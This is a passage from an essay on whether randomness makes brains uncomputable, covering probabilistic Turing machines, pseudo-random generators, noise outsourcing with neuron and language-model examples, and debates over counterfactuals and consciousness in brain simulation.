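Any finite sequence is computable, because a program can contain the whole sequence. The instruction "print 0110100" computes that sequence, whatever process produced it. But even the shortest program for a sequence is usually about as long as the sequence. There are 2^n sequences of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one sequence in 1,000 has a program more than 10 digits shorter than itself.

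No experiment could show that a device produces sequences no computer can generate, because experimenters collect only finite sequences, and a computer can print any finite sequence. MIT Technology Review (2010) discussed evidence that, taken at face value, showed that a quantum device called Quantis produces such sequences, but that evidence also came from finite sequences.

A human life also contains a finite number of random events. Suppose a brain has 10^15 synapses, a generous estimate, and each receives four spikes a second for 80 years. That makes about 10^25 events. At one bit per event, a complete record would fill more than a trillion terabytes. Nobody can make such a recording, but a computer with enough storage could replay it. A brain's run is therefore computable, and the obstacle to reproducing it is that nobody knows what the run was or will be.

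### What a random device adds to a computer

A computer with a random device might still be able to do something that no deterministic computer can. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, including Claude Shannon, worked out when it can. Their machine prints symbols as it reads an endless stream of 0s and 1s from a random device. Each digit is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. They asked which sets of symbols such a machine can list, or "enumerate".

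Since the output depends on chance, they had to define what it means to list a set. On their weaker definition, a machine lists a set if it eventually prints each member with probability above one half and each non-member with probability one half or less. On their stricter definition, the machine must have a nonzero chance of printing all the members and nothing else. They proved that the same sets can be listed under both definitions, which are also the sets a machine can list when its input stream is the binary expansion of p.

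Suppose a machine has a random device that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is computable, as with a fair coin (p = 1/2), a deterministic machine can generate the digits of p, so the device doesn't make any new set listable. If p is uncomputable, a machine with the device can list new sets, such as the digits of p together with their positions.

The proof for a computable p replaces chance with exhaustive search. A deterministic machine goes through every possible input of one digit, then every input of two digits, then three, and so on. It works out what the random machine would print after each input. An input of n digits that contains k ones has probability

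p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

For each symbol, the deterministic machine adds up the probabilities of all n-digit inputs that lead the random machine to print it. As n grows, the total rises towards the probability that the random machine ever prints the symbol. Once the total passes one half, the deterministic machine prints the symbol.

For example, suppose the random machine uses a fair coin and prints A when it first reads two 1s in a row. The totals for inputs of two, three, four and five digits are 1/4, 3/8, 1/2 and 19/32, so the deterministic machine prints A when it reaches five digits, where the total first exceeds 1/2. If the random machine prints B only when its first digit is 1, the total for B stays at exactly 1/2, so the deterministic machine never prints B.

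The stricter definition requires one more step. If a machine has any nonzero chance of printing exactly the right set, then some finite opening sequence of digits raises that chance above one half. A programmer can build this sequence into the machine and then apply the same search.

If p is uncomputable, the random machine gains its advantage by counting the 1s among its random digits. After a million digits, the proportion of 1s is typically within 0.0005 of p, and longer counts give more digits of p. This method is extremely slow. One example machine in the paper reads 100^s random digits to find the sth binary place of p, so the tenth place takes 10^20 digits.

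The theorem is about sets determined by a machine's probability distribution, not about the output of a single run. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the theorem, objects that the result looks like nonsense. An endless series of fair coin flips is uncomputable with probability 1, so a machine that copies the flips onto its output tape seems to do what no deterministic machine can. But the machine prints a different sequence each time, and it has no chance of printing any particular uncomputable sequence specified in advance.

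The theorem does not cover speed, and a random device may still save time or memory. Nobody has proved the conjecture, known as P = BPP, that deterministic programs can match fast randomised ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that P = BPP was not among the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Those results did include L = BPL, the corresponding statement for memory, which means that any yes-or-no problem a randomised program can solve with very little memory also has a deterministic solution that uses about as little.

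### Uncomputable probabilities in a finite life

Synapses might have an uncomputable release probability, which is not far-fetched because almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are uncomputable. No program could then calculate all the digits of the probability. By the 1956 theorem, such a brain could, given endless time, list something that no deterministic machine can, but this makes almost no difference over a human lifetime.

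Suppose that a synapse releases neurotransmitter with probability p, and that a program simulates it with probability q, which is p cut off after 103 binary places. Suppose also that the same random number between 0 and 1 determines both outcomes. The real synapse releases if the number is below p, and the simulated one releases if it is below q. The outcomes differ only if the number falls between q and p, a gap of less than 1/2^103, or about 10^−31.

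Over 10^25 events, the probability of even one disagreement is less than

10^25 × 2^−103 ≈ 0.99 × 10^−6,

which is just under one in a million. As long as there has been no disagreement, both histories are in the same state and use the same probabilities, so the calculation also works when one event affects the next. With probability above 0.999999, the two histories are identical from beginning to end. Cutting off the digits therefore changes the probability of anything that could happen in that lifetime, such as the person saying yes to a proposal on a particular day, by less than one in a million.

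If the estimate of 10^25 events is too low, the simulation needs ten more places for every thousandfold increase. If it also had to include 10^34 random openings of ion channels, 133 places would be enough.

Some program contains the correct first 103 binary places of the release probability p, even if nobody can tell which program it is. An experimenter would need more than 10^61 trials to measure p that precisely by counting releases. The brain in question contains only 10^25 such events, so its history could not reveal the later digits either. In practice, neuroscientists know release probabilities to perhaps two decimal places, and this imprecision limits a simulation far more than uncomputability does.

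The calculation applies when the probabilities are fixed numbers or can be computed from the state. If a probability depended on the state in an uncomputable way, the program would need a table of the probabilities for every state that could arise, which might be far too large to store.

### Pseudo-random generators

A computer that samples from a probabilistic law needs random numbers, and most computers get them from a pseudo-random generator. Strictly speaking, the generator's output does not have the right distribution. A 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values, so the generator can produce at most that many sequences, a negligible share of those that a long series of coin tosses could produce.

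In 1982 Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and independently Andrew Yao, proposed a more useful standard. In Yao's version, a test is a program that reads a sequence and either accepts or rejects it. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the seed. A generator is good if every efficient test accepts its output almost exactly as often as it accepts sequences of coin tosses. As the seed gets longer, the difference between the two acceptance probabilities must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every higher power of 1/n.

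The restriction to efficient tests is necessary because a test with unlimited time could try every seed and check whether any produces the sequence. No conceivable computer could make the 10^77 attempts this would require.

Blum and Micali required that no efficient program can predict a generator's next digit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. Yao proved that a generator that meets this requirement passes every efficient test. Suppose an efficient test accepts 1,000-digit pseudo-random sequences with probability 0.6 and sequences of coin tosses with probability 0.5. In a mixed sequence, the first k digits come from the generator and the rest from a coin. As k goes from 0 to 1,000, the probability of acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so at least one extra digit from the generator must raise it by 0.0001 or more. A programmer can then use the test to predict that digit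 from the earlier ones with probability at least 0.5001. If no efficient program can predict that well, no such test exists.

Blum and Micali's generator calculates each new value by raising a fixed number to the power of the previous value and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime. With the fixed number 2, the prime 13 and the seed 5, the first new value is 6, the remainder of 2^5 = 32. The next is 12, the remainder of 2^6 = 64, and the values continue 1, 2, 4, 3, 8, 9 before returning to 5. Printing 1 for values above 6 and 0 for the others gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. With a prime hundreds of digits long, calculating each new value is still quick, but there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the previous value from it.

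This standard matters for brain simulation because the simulation can itself serve as a test. Suppose that a simulated person accepts an offer in 50% of runs with coin tosses but in 60% of runs with pseudo-random numbers. Running the simulation and noting the answer would then distinguish the pseudo-random numbers from the coin tosses. If the simulation is efficient, no good generator can produce such a difference. The same is true of any other feature of the simulation that a program could check in a reasonable time, such as a neuron's firing rate or the contents of a conversation.

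### The unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that good generators exist. Johan Håstad and colleagues showed that they exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse for nearly all inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because finding the primes from their product seems much harder. Howard points out in *The Most Annoying Math Problem* (2023) that nobody knows whether one-way functions exist, and that a proof that they do would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

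P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. If a function is easy to compute, a computer can quickly check whether a proposed input gives a certain output. If P = NP, it could also find such an input quickly, so no function would be one-way. A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that one-way functions exist, because the hard cases might be rare.

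The question was still open in late November 2026, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). That week, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs about what Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) called a mathematical cousin of P versus NP. In October, as Aaronson reported, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a central NP problem. The new algorithm still takes longer than any fixed power of the problem's size, so one-way functions could still exist.

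The security of particular generators is less certain than the general assumption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that quantum computers could efficiently break most of today's public-key encryption. The same kind of attack would work on Blum and Micali's generator, but other generators have no known efficient quantum attack. Axios quoted Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back important discoveries about cryptography, so some candidate functions may be weaker than is publicly known.

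The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. According to Quanta Magazine, the cryptographers Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a certain version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute. Pseudo-random sequences have short programs and coin tosses almost never do, so a quick way to find the shortest program would make it possible to tell any generator's output from coin tosses.

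If one-way functions do not exist, every generator fails some efficient test. Even then, a simulated brain would go wrong only if its activity amounted to such a test, and there is no reason to expect that to happen by chance. A theorem that Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s also partly removes the need to assume that one-way functions exist. It gives a generator whose output passes every test that uses limited memory. For a process that has a state of S binary digits and uses R random digits, a seed of roughly S × log₂R digits is enough. If a brain's state takes up 10^16 digits, about 10^18 truly random digits could replace the 10^25 or more that its synapses use.

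### A bad generator, and physical noise

Many generators in scientific software never met Yao's standard. In 1992 the physicists Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong tested several on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. They chose a small two-dimensional grid because its exact energy was known. They used an efficient method that builds a cluster of aligned magnets, adding each neighbour with a fixed probability, then flips the whole cluster at once.

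In a simulation using the cluster method, a respected generator called R250 gave an energy that was wrong by far more than the statistical error. A simpler generator with a worse reputation came closer. R250 makes each new number by comparing the binary digits of the numbers 103 and 250 places back, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. In any binary place, the new number and the two earlier ones therefore always contain an even number of 1s. A program that checks for this pattern detects it at once, but many standard tests of the time did not check for it. The cluster method uses random numbers in bursts whose length depends on the numbers themselves, so the pattern distorted the sizes of the clusters.

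Physicists caught the mistake because they knew the right answer, which nobody would know for a simulated brain. Researchers could instead run the simulation with several unrelated generators and compare the results, or use a generator designed for cryptography, in which a pattern as simple as R250's would be a serious flaw.

They could also avoid the problem by using physical noise. Linux turns hardware irregularities, such as variations in the timing of device signals, into random numbers that any program can use, as martdowd (2016) mentions in a discussion of Church's thesis in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*. Other devices take their random digits from quantum events. A computer with such a source does more than calculate, but it is otherwise an ordinary computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) quotes two computer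 scientists who treat the probabilistic Turing machine, which has a random element, as the standard model of ordinary computation.

### Does randomness show that nature is uncomputable?

Defenders of step 2 can reply that the question was whether a computer can do what a random physical system does, and that a computer hasn't done this if it gets its randomness from another physical system. Copeland and Shagrir discuss a precise version of this objection, aimed at what they call the bold physical Church-Turing thesis. This thesis holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. It is a claim about nature and goes far beyond the original thesis, which was about what clerks can compute with pencil and paper.

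A device that emitted one undetermined binary digit a second forever would almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence, which no Turing machine could print. Allowing for limited accuracy doesn't help, because a binary digit can't be nearly correct. If such a device is physically possible, the bold thesis is false. Copeland and Piccinini have both argued along these lines. Copeland and Shagrir add that nobody knows whether a physical system could produce random digits without limit, and they regard the thesis as an open empirical question.

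The argument is sound if simulating a system means reproducing its particular run, because the sequence of digits the device happens to produce is uncomputable. But the thesis can also be read as requiring a Turing machine to capture only the system's probability law, and the device is consistent with that reading because its law is computable. A Turing machine supplied with random digits can sample from this law. Even without them, it can calculate the probability of every finite stretch of output, which is 1/2^n for any particular n digits.

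Even when read as a claim about runs, the argument works only for a device that never stops, and brains do stop. The philosopher Pruss (2022) offers a way around this. He considers how a daily coin toss would come out on each future day if he lived forever. If there is a fact about every such toss, those facts define an endless sequence, almost certainly uncomputable, even though he will die. One could say the same about a brain's random events. But this assumes that there are facts about how undetermined events would have turned out in situations that never arise. Someone who thinks the tosses are undetermined has good reason to doubt that, because nothing in the actual world would make one answer right and the other wrong.

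Copeland argues that a computer with a random element also refutes the modest physical thesis, which concerns only the functions that physical computing systems compute. His co-author Shagrir disagrees, because he denies that such a computer computes the digits it produces. In *physical computability*, a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, one contributor wrote that a process that gives different results for identical inputs is hardly an algorithm, which supports Shagrir's view.

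In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) proposes that a process is relevant to the thesis only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of a function that the observer wants. In a comment on the blog post *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*, he explained that the function must be defined independently of running the process. Addition meets this requirement, since 7 + 5 is 12 whether or not anyone uses a calculator, but "whatever this device emits on day n" does not. So although Piccinini accepts that randomness can refute the bold thesis, he doesn't think any proposed counterexample has yet refuted the modest one.

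The 1956 theorem supports this criterion. A random device with a computable probability cannot help a machine list any set, specified in advance, that a deterministic machine could not list. If the brain's random events have computable probabilities and the rest of its activity is computable, those events cannot enable a mathematician to answer questions that no computer could ever answer. Lucas used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about his machine containing a lump of radium.

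## Can the randomness be separated from a deterministic core?

The one-line program for a synapse, which compares a random number with 0.3, separates the randomness from a deterministic core. A theorem in probability theory shows that the same can be done for any process that has a probability law, even one as complicated as a brain, whose probabilities change with its state.

### The theorem

Let X be the present state of a process and Y the next state. According to the theorem, there is a fixed function f and a random number U such that

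Y = f(X, U),

where U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of X, so that knowing the state is no help in guessing U. Applying f again and again, with a fresh U each time, produces a whole history. Probability theorists call this noise outsourcing and usually cite Olav Kallenberg's textbook *Foundations of Modern Probability*. Information theorists call it the functional representation lemma. *Markov chains in random environment with applications in queueing theory* (2019) describes the repeated version as a standard construction.

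The proof is short when Y is a single number. Suppose a neuron in a certain state fires 0, 1 or 2 spikes in the next moment, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cumulative distribution F(y) is the probability of at most y spikes, so it takes the values 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A draw of U then sets the number of spikes to the smallest y for which F(y) is at least U. If U = 0.62, the neuron fires one spike. The result is at most y exactly when U is at most F(y), which happens with probability F(y), so every outcome has the right probability.

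The state affects the number of spikes only through F. If a stronger input changes the three probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then F takes the values 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the same U = 0.62 now gives two spikes.

*Network Compression* (2013) gives this proof and extends it to several variables by choosing them one at a time. A program chooses the first neuron's spikes, then chooses the second's using its cumulative distribution given both the present state and what the first neuron has just done. This preserves correlations between the neurons. The method uses a separate random number for each variable, but one is enough in principle, because its digits can be divided among the variables. For example, taking alternate digits of 0.374159… gives 0.345… and 0.719….

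The mathematician John Conway treated the matter as too simple to need a theorem. On the first page of *Regular Algebra and Finite Machines* (1971), in a passage that Phillips quotes, Conway admitted that real machines are unreliable but chose to study deterministic ones. He wrote that the deterministic theory could include the probabilistic one by "adding new input facilities accessible only to gremlins", the imaginary creatures that airmen blamed for mechanical faults. Such a machine is deterministic, but it seems random to anyone who can't see the gremlins' inputs.

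The theorem does not show that a brain contains anything like U. *Exchangeable random measures* (2013) states that applying the theorem may require adding randomness that the original process lacked. In the first example, any U between 0.5 and 0.8 makes the neuron fire once. The neuron's history therefore determines only a range for U, and a mathematician who wants an exact value has to pick one at random from it.

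Still, anyone with a complete record of a run could work out a suitable stream this way. A program that fed this stream to f would reproduce the run, and if it used fresh random numbers instead, it would sample from the law.

### An ion channel

When experimenters repeatedly apply the same voltage step to a single ion channel, they record a different random pattern of opening and closing each time, as *Parameter inference for stochastic reaction models of ion channel gating* explains. Suppose a closed channel opens at a rate of 100 per second, meaning that it has a 0.1% chance of opening in any 10 microseconds. The probability that it is still closed after t seconds is e^(−100t). Setting this equal to U and solving for t gives the wait:

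t = −ln(U) / 100.

The channel opens after 6.9 milliseconds if U = 0.5, about 1 millisecond if U = 0.9, and 23 milliseconds if U = 0.1.

Gillespie's algorithm, which Daniel Gillespie developed in the 1970s for chemical reactions, extends this to many channels. Pikovsky and Deser (2026) set out the steps in *Effect of Ion Channel Randomness on Sensitivity of Neurons*. Suppose a patch of membrane has 40 channels, 10 of them open. Each closed channel opens at a rate of 100 per second, and each open one closes at 50 per second. The total rate is then 30 × 100 + 10 × 50 = 3,500 events per second. A random number U between 0 and 1 sets the wait for the next event, −ln(U)/3,500 seconds, which is about 0.2 milliseconds if U = 0.5. A second random number makes the event an opening with probability 3,000/3,500, or about 86%, and otherwise a closing. The program then updates the number of open channels,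 recalculates the rates and repeats.

In a real neuron, the rates depend on the voltage, which in turn depends on which channels are open. Pikovsky and Deser account for this without altering the random number U. They use −ln(U) as a target, which is about 0.69 when U = 0.5. As the voltage changes, the program keeps a running total of the rate multiplied by the time elapsed, and the event happens when the total reaches the target. Suppose the rate for one channel is 100 per second for the first 4 milliseconds, which contributes 0.40, and the voltage then raises it to 400 per second. The remaining 0.29 takes only another 0.7 milliseconds, so the channel opens after 4.7 milliseconds instead of 6.9. The voltage has changed the result of applying f to U, but U is still independent of the voltage. The same method works for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic description of how a neuron produces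 a spike, which has 28 kinds of random event.

Anderson, Ermentrout and Thomas (2014), in *Stochastic Representations of Ion Channel Kinetics and Exact Stochastic Simulation*, describe a neuron's whole history as a function of its starting state and several streams of random events. They also tested the effect of a slight error in the deterministic core by simulating a neuron with 40 calcium and 40 potassium channels twice, once exactly and once with a common approximation that holds the channels' opening and closing rates constant between channel events. Both simulations had the same starting state and the same random streams. The first spikes nearly coincided, but the next two were noticeably out of step, and the two sequences had become effectively uncorrelated before the tenth spike.

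Yet with at least 20 channels of each type, the shortcut hardly affected the share of time the simulation spent at each voltage. With five or fewer, the difference was obvious. A small error in f can therefore prevent a simulation from reproducing a particular run while leaving the probabilities almost right.

Neuroscientists also use this separation in experiments. In *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision*, the researchers generated a simulated neuron's random input in advance and reused it in every trial. With the input held fixed, they could measure how much the neuron's own channel noise disturbed its spike timing.

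### A language model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word. A neural network uses the text so far to compute a score for each candidate. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The usual rule makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. This gives weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing them by their total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into three stretches of these lengths, ending at 0.665, 0.910 and 1. If the random number U is 0.70, it falls in the middle stretch, so the program picks the second word. It then adds that word to the text and repeats the process.

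The state here is the text so far, and the network that computes the scores is deterministic. U is the only source of randomness. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) write the step as a function of the network's probabilities and some noise, and point out that such a function always exists.

### What the theorem requires

The present state has to include any information about the past that affects the next step. For example, a synapse may be less likely to release neurotransmitter just after a release, because fewer vesicles are ready. A program that used a constant probability of 0.3 could get the average right but would produce too many releases in quick succession. Including the number of ready vesicles in the state solves this problem.

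This works for any process with memory. *Bifurcations of stationary measures of random diffeomorphisms* gives the example of the equation

x(n+1) = μ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1)),

in which the next value depends on the present value and the one before it. If the state is the pair of the present and previous values, the next pair depends only on the present pair. Choosing μ at random at each step then gives an ordinary random process.

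The noise can also have memory. Suppose the neurons around a cell are either quiet or busy, and stay that way at each step with probability 0.9. A record of "quiet" and "busy" cannot serve as the stream, because each entry helps predict the next. But a programmer can make "quiet" or "busy" part of the state and use a fresh U to decide whether it switches. *Finitude of physical measures for Markovian random maps* (2025) gives a general construction for turning noise with memory into independent noise acting on a larger state. In the extreme case, the theorem would still apply, but the state would have to include the whole past, so the simulation would need more and more storage.

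Noise whose strength depends on the network's state is easier to handle. If a neuron's voltage fluctuates by about 1 mV when its neighbours are quiet and 3 mV when they are busy, the program can draw a random number from the same distribution in both cases and multiply it by 1 or 3. The randomness can therefore be separated out even though synaptic variation depends on the network's state, a dependence that Jordan and colleagues saw as a problem for sampling models.

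The theorem also requires the process to have a probability law, because without probabilities there is no cumulative distribution to invert. Eddington's will, which changes the odds inside the brain, would meet this requirement if the new odds depended in some regular way on the state of the will, because the will could then be included in the process's state. If nothing fixed the odds, there would be no f. *Brainchildren*, the Bactra Review's review of a book of essays by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, includes a similar qualification in its remark that algorithms can use noise "of specified sorts". Quantum mechanics supplies probabilities, although it restricts how f and U can be divided among distant particles.

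Finally, the theorem shows only that f exists, but a programmer needs an f that a computer can calculate. If a program can calculate the cumulative distribution to any precision, it can keep calculating digits until it is clear which outcome U selects. This fails only if U falls exactly on a boundary between two outcomes, which has probability zero. Uncomputable probabilities matter little if they are fixed numbers, like the synapse's release probability, but the problem would be much more serious if the probabilities depended on the state in an uncomputable way.

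Computing f may also be impractical. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026), in *Generalized Engression Models*, train neural networks to act as f, using data on varied outcomes, such as which of 242 plant species grow on a plot of arctic land. They prove that a suitable f exists for every kind of outcome they consider, but they need extra conditions to show that it can be continuous, which would allow a neural network to approximate it. The noise can follow any distribution, uniform or not, in which no single value has a positive probability.

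A brain that meets these requirements has a deterministic core in the mathematical sense, so step 2 of the argument is false if simulating a brain means sampling from its probability law. But the theorem allows more than one such core.

### Many cores for the same law

In the language model example, U = 0.70 selected the second word because the program listed the words from most to least likely. If it had listed them from least to most likely, the stretches would have ended at 0.090, 0.335 and 1, and U = 0.70 would have selected the most likely word. Both programs choose each word with the same probability, so no statistical test of their output could tell them apart. *Exchangeable random measures* calls f "highly non-unique".

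The difference matters when someone asks what would have happened if the state had been different. Suppose a mechanism receives an input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the input. One possible core outputs the random bit U itself, so f = U. Another outputs U XOR x, which is 1 if U and x differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Random bit U | f = U, input 0 | f = U, input 1 | f = U XOR x, input 0 | f = U XOR x, input 1 |
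|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every column, the output is 1 half the time. Suppose the input was 0 and the output was 1, which means U was 1 under both functions. If the input had been 1, the output would still have been 1 under f = U but 0 under f = U XOR x.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a more familiar version, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A player guesses the result of a hidden coin toss. In one game, the player wins if the guess is right. In the other, the player wins if the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. The player wins half the time in either game with any strategy. But a different guess would have turned a win into a loss in the first game and changed nothing in the second.

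Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: how often something is observed to happen, how often it happens when an experimenter intervenes to set x to a chosen value, and, for counterfactuals, what would have happened on a particular occasion if x had been different. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, proves that no experiment that sets the variables to chosen values can distinguish the core U from the core U XOR x. With 1,000 independent mechanisms of this kind, all 2^1,000 ways to assign the cores give the same results in every such experiment. Holding U fixed while changing x would distinguish them, but Emadi's experiments do not include setting U, the noise.

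*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) extends the example to mechanisms with n possible outputs. In one model, the mechanism picks an output at random and ignores the input. In the other, it picks a random one-to-one pairing of inputs with outputs. In both models, any given input leads to each output with probability 1/n. But on any given occasion, two different inputs would have led to the same output in the first model and to different outputs in the second.

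The law usually narrows down the counterfactuals without settling them. Suppose a synapse releases neurotransmitter with probability 0.3 when calcium is low and 0.5 when it is high. In one core, the synapse releases at low calcium if U is below 0.3 and at high calcium if U is below 0.5. Switching the calcium level then changes the outcome only when U lies between 0.3 and 0.5, which is 20% of the time. In another core, the synapse releases at low calcium if U is below 0.3 and at high calcium if U is above 0.5. The release probabilities are the same, but switching the calcium level now changes the outcome 80% of the time. The formula in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) shows that 20% and 80% are the extremes, and other cores give every value in between.

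More data would not help, because nobody can put one brain through the same moment twice with different inputs. Similarly, a medical trial cannot show how a particular patient would have done on the other treatment, because nobody can give one patient both treatments under identical conditions. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) describes an example from the statistician Philip Dawid in which the answer depends on a quantity that appears in neither observations nor randomised trials.

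### Replaying the noise

Programmers who want a simulation to have definite counterfactuals have to choose a deterministic core. For language models, Chatzi and colleagues chose one that gives each word its own random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds this number to the logarithm of the word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) uses an equivalent method, which gives each outcome a random waiting time and picks the outcome with the shortest. Likelier outcomes tend to have shorter waiting times.

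Chatzi and colleagues chose this core because it is stable. If the probabilities change but the noise stays the same, the program switches to another word only if that word has become more likely relative to the original choice. They had a model write a story about a sea captain named Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. Then they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. When they replayed the original noise, the new story matched the original for longer, but Maeve found the island and was reunited with her lost love.

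They repeated the test with two models and 2,000 prompts, changing one word in each reply. Replaying the noise kept the rest of the reply closer to the original than fresh noise did. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same technique to find out how a piece of student writing might have looked if it had deserved a different score. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise that could have produced a finished text.

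All these results depend on the choice of core. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that stability may not suit every application, and they also tried a standard sampler without it. The story about Maeve is what the model would have written with the Gumbel core. Another core that produced the same story about Lyra might have produced a different one about Maeve.

A simulated neuron's randomness can be separated from a deterministic core in more than one way. Anderson and colleagues describe two exact cores for a neuron with random ion channels. Gillespie's method uses one stream of random numbers for when events happen and another for which event happens, while the second core uses a separate stream for each kind of event. Both give the same probabilities for the neuron's behavior. But if a researcher changes the neuron slightly, perhaps by altering its capacitance, and replays the same random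 numbers to see what it would have done, one core can produce a history much closer to the original than the other does.

### Does consciousness depend on counterfactuals?

Many philosophers think that running a program involves more than going through the right sequence of states. A film of a calculator shows the right digits in the right order, but it would show the same digits if someone pressed different keys. In the 1990s David Chalmers used this point against the suggestion that a rock implements every program because its states can always be mapped onto the program's. He argued that a system implements a program only if it would also have gone through the right states given other inputs. On this view, if consciousness depends on running the right program, it depends partly on what the system would have done with inputs it never received. Tim Maudlin had argued in 1989 that this is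 a serious problem for computational theories of consciousness, because it is odd for an experience to depend on machinery that is doing nothing at the time.

Chalmers and Maudlin were mainly concerned with deterministic programs, for which "what would have happened" has one answer. For a random process, the phrase could refer to probabilities or to the outcome on that particular occasion. If the input had been 1, the cores U and U XOR x would each have had a one-half chance of outputting 1, but their outputs on that occasion would have differed.

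Someone who ties consciousness to particular outcomes has a real objection to the separation. A programmer simulating a brain has to choose a deterministic core, and the choice may depend on something as trivial as the order in which the outcomes were listed. The simulation would then have the brain's probabilities but not necessarily its counterfactuals, and no experiment on the brain's voltages and spikes could show whether the counterfactuals matched.

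A functionalist can reply that only the probabilities matter. On Putnam's version of functionalism, U and U XOR x belong to the same mind, because they have the same table of probabilities. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, also defines consciousness in terms of what a system would do if someone put it in other states. But it too uses the probabilities of transitions between states, so it does not distinguish between these cores either. (Its supporters do deny that an ordinary computer running a brain simulation would be conscious, because of how the computer's hardware is organised.)

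The functionalist can add that the stricter view has a strange consequence. Two brains could respond with the same probabilities to every possible stimulus, and to any way an experimenter might set their neurons, and yet one could be conscious and the other not. This is a much stronger claim than the usual one that behaviour is not enough for consciousness. An experimenter could tell a film from a calculator, or a real conversationalist from a giant table of stored replies, by interfering with their parts. Someone who already believes that facts about consciousness can be undetectable may accept the consequence, but would need a reason to think that these particular counterfactuals matter.

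There may also be no counterfactuals for the simulation to match. If a vesicle's release is truly undetermined, there is probably no fact about whether it would have released on that occasion had the calcium level been higher. If molecular details determine the release, there is such a fact, but then the simulation could in principle include those details, and one core would be correct. The programmer would then be limited by ignorance of the molecules, not by what computers can do.

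The objector might answer that if the brain has no definite counterfactuals, a simulation that has them still differs from it. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser's example of an undetermined coin toss supports this. If you decline to bet and the coin lands heads, most people agree that you would have won by betting on heads, because your bet would not have affected the coin. By the same reasoning, a noise source separate from the simulated brain would have supplied the same number if the brain's state had been different, so f would have given a definite result.

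But a programmer can avoid this with a different core. The computer could have one physical noise source for when the input is 0 and another for when it is 1, and switch on only the one it needs. If the input is 0, the source for 1 never produces a number, and whether there is a fact about what it would have produced is as doubtful as it is for the vesicle. A brain has far too many possible states for each to have its own source, but each simulated synapse could have one source for each range of release probabilities. So even someone who thinks the brain's lack of definite counterfactuals matters to consciousness could ask for a different core rather than give up on separating the randomness from it.

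## Is a simulation complete if its thoughts take a different course?

Suppose a computer simulates someone's brain with a deterministic program that takes random numbers from a generator. The probabilities are correct, but the simulated synapses soon release neurotransmitter at different moments from the real ones. Eventually the simulated person may be thinking about lunch while the original is thinking about work. In late 2024, Euan McLean and Steven Byrnes debated whether this difference matters on the forum LessWrong.

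### McLean's argument

McLean argued against a claim he called practical computational functionalism. It says that a computer simulating a brain in simplified form, for example as a network of spiking neurons, would produce the same conscious experience as that brain. The computer must be non-quantum, fit on the surface of the Earth, and run the simulation at least as fast as the brain. A theoretical version lets the simulation include every atom. McLean's *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, which opened the series, notes that there are also claims between these two.

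McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argued that the practical claim is probably wrong. The claim requires a level of description that is simple enough to simulate and contains everything that determines the experience. The level must also be causally closed, meaning its present state and a narrow set of inputs are enough to predict its future states without lower-level details. Computer chips have such a level, since engineers can predict what a chip will compute from the charges in its transistors without following individual electrons.

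McLean doubted that the brain has a level of description that is both simple and closed, meaning that nothing outside it affects what happens within it. Whether a neuron fires depends on the paths of neurotransmitter molecules, the state of the surrounding glial cells, blood flow, temperature and the supply of ATP, the molecule that powers cells. A programmer could add ATP to the simulation, but the movement of ATP depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and heat. Each addition brings the level closer to being closed but makes it less simple.

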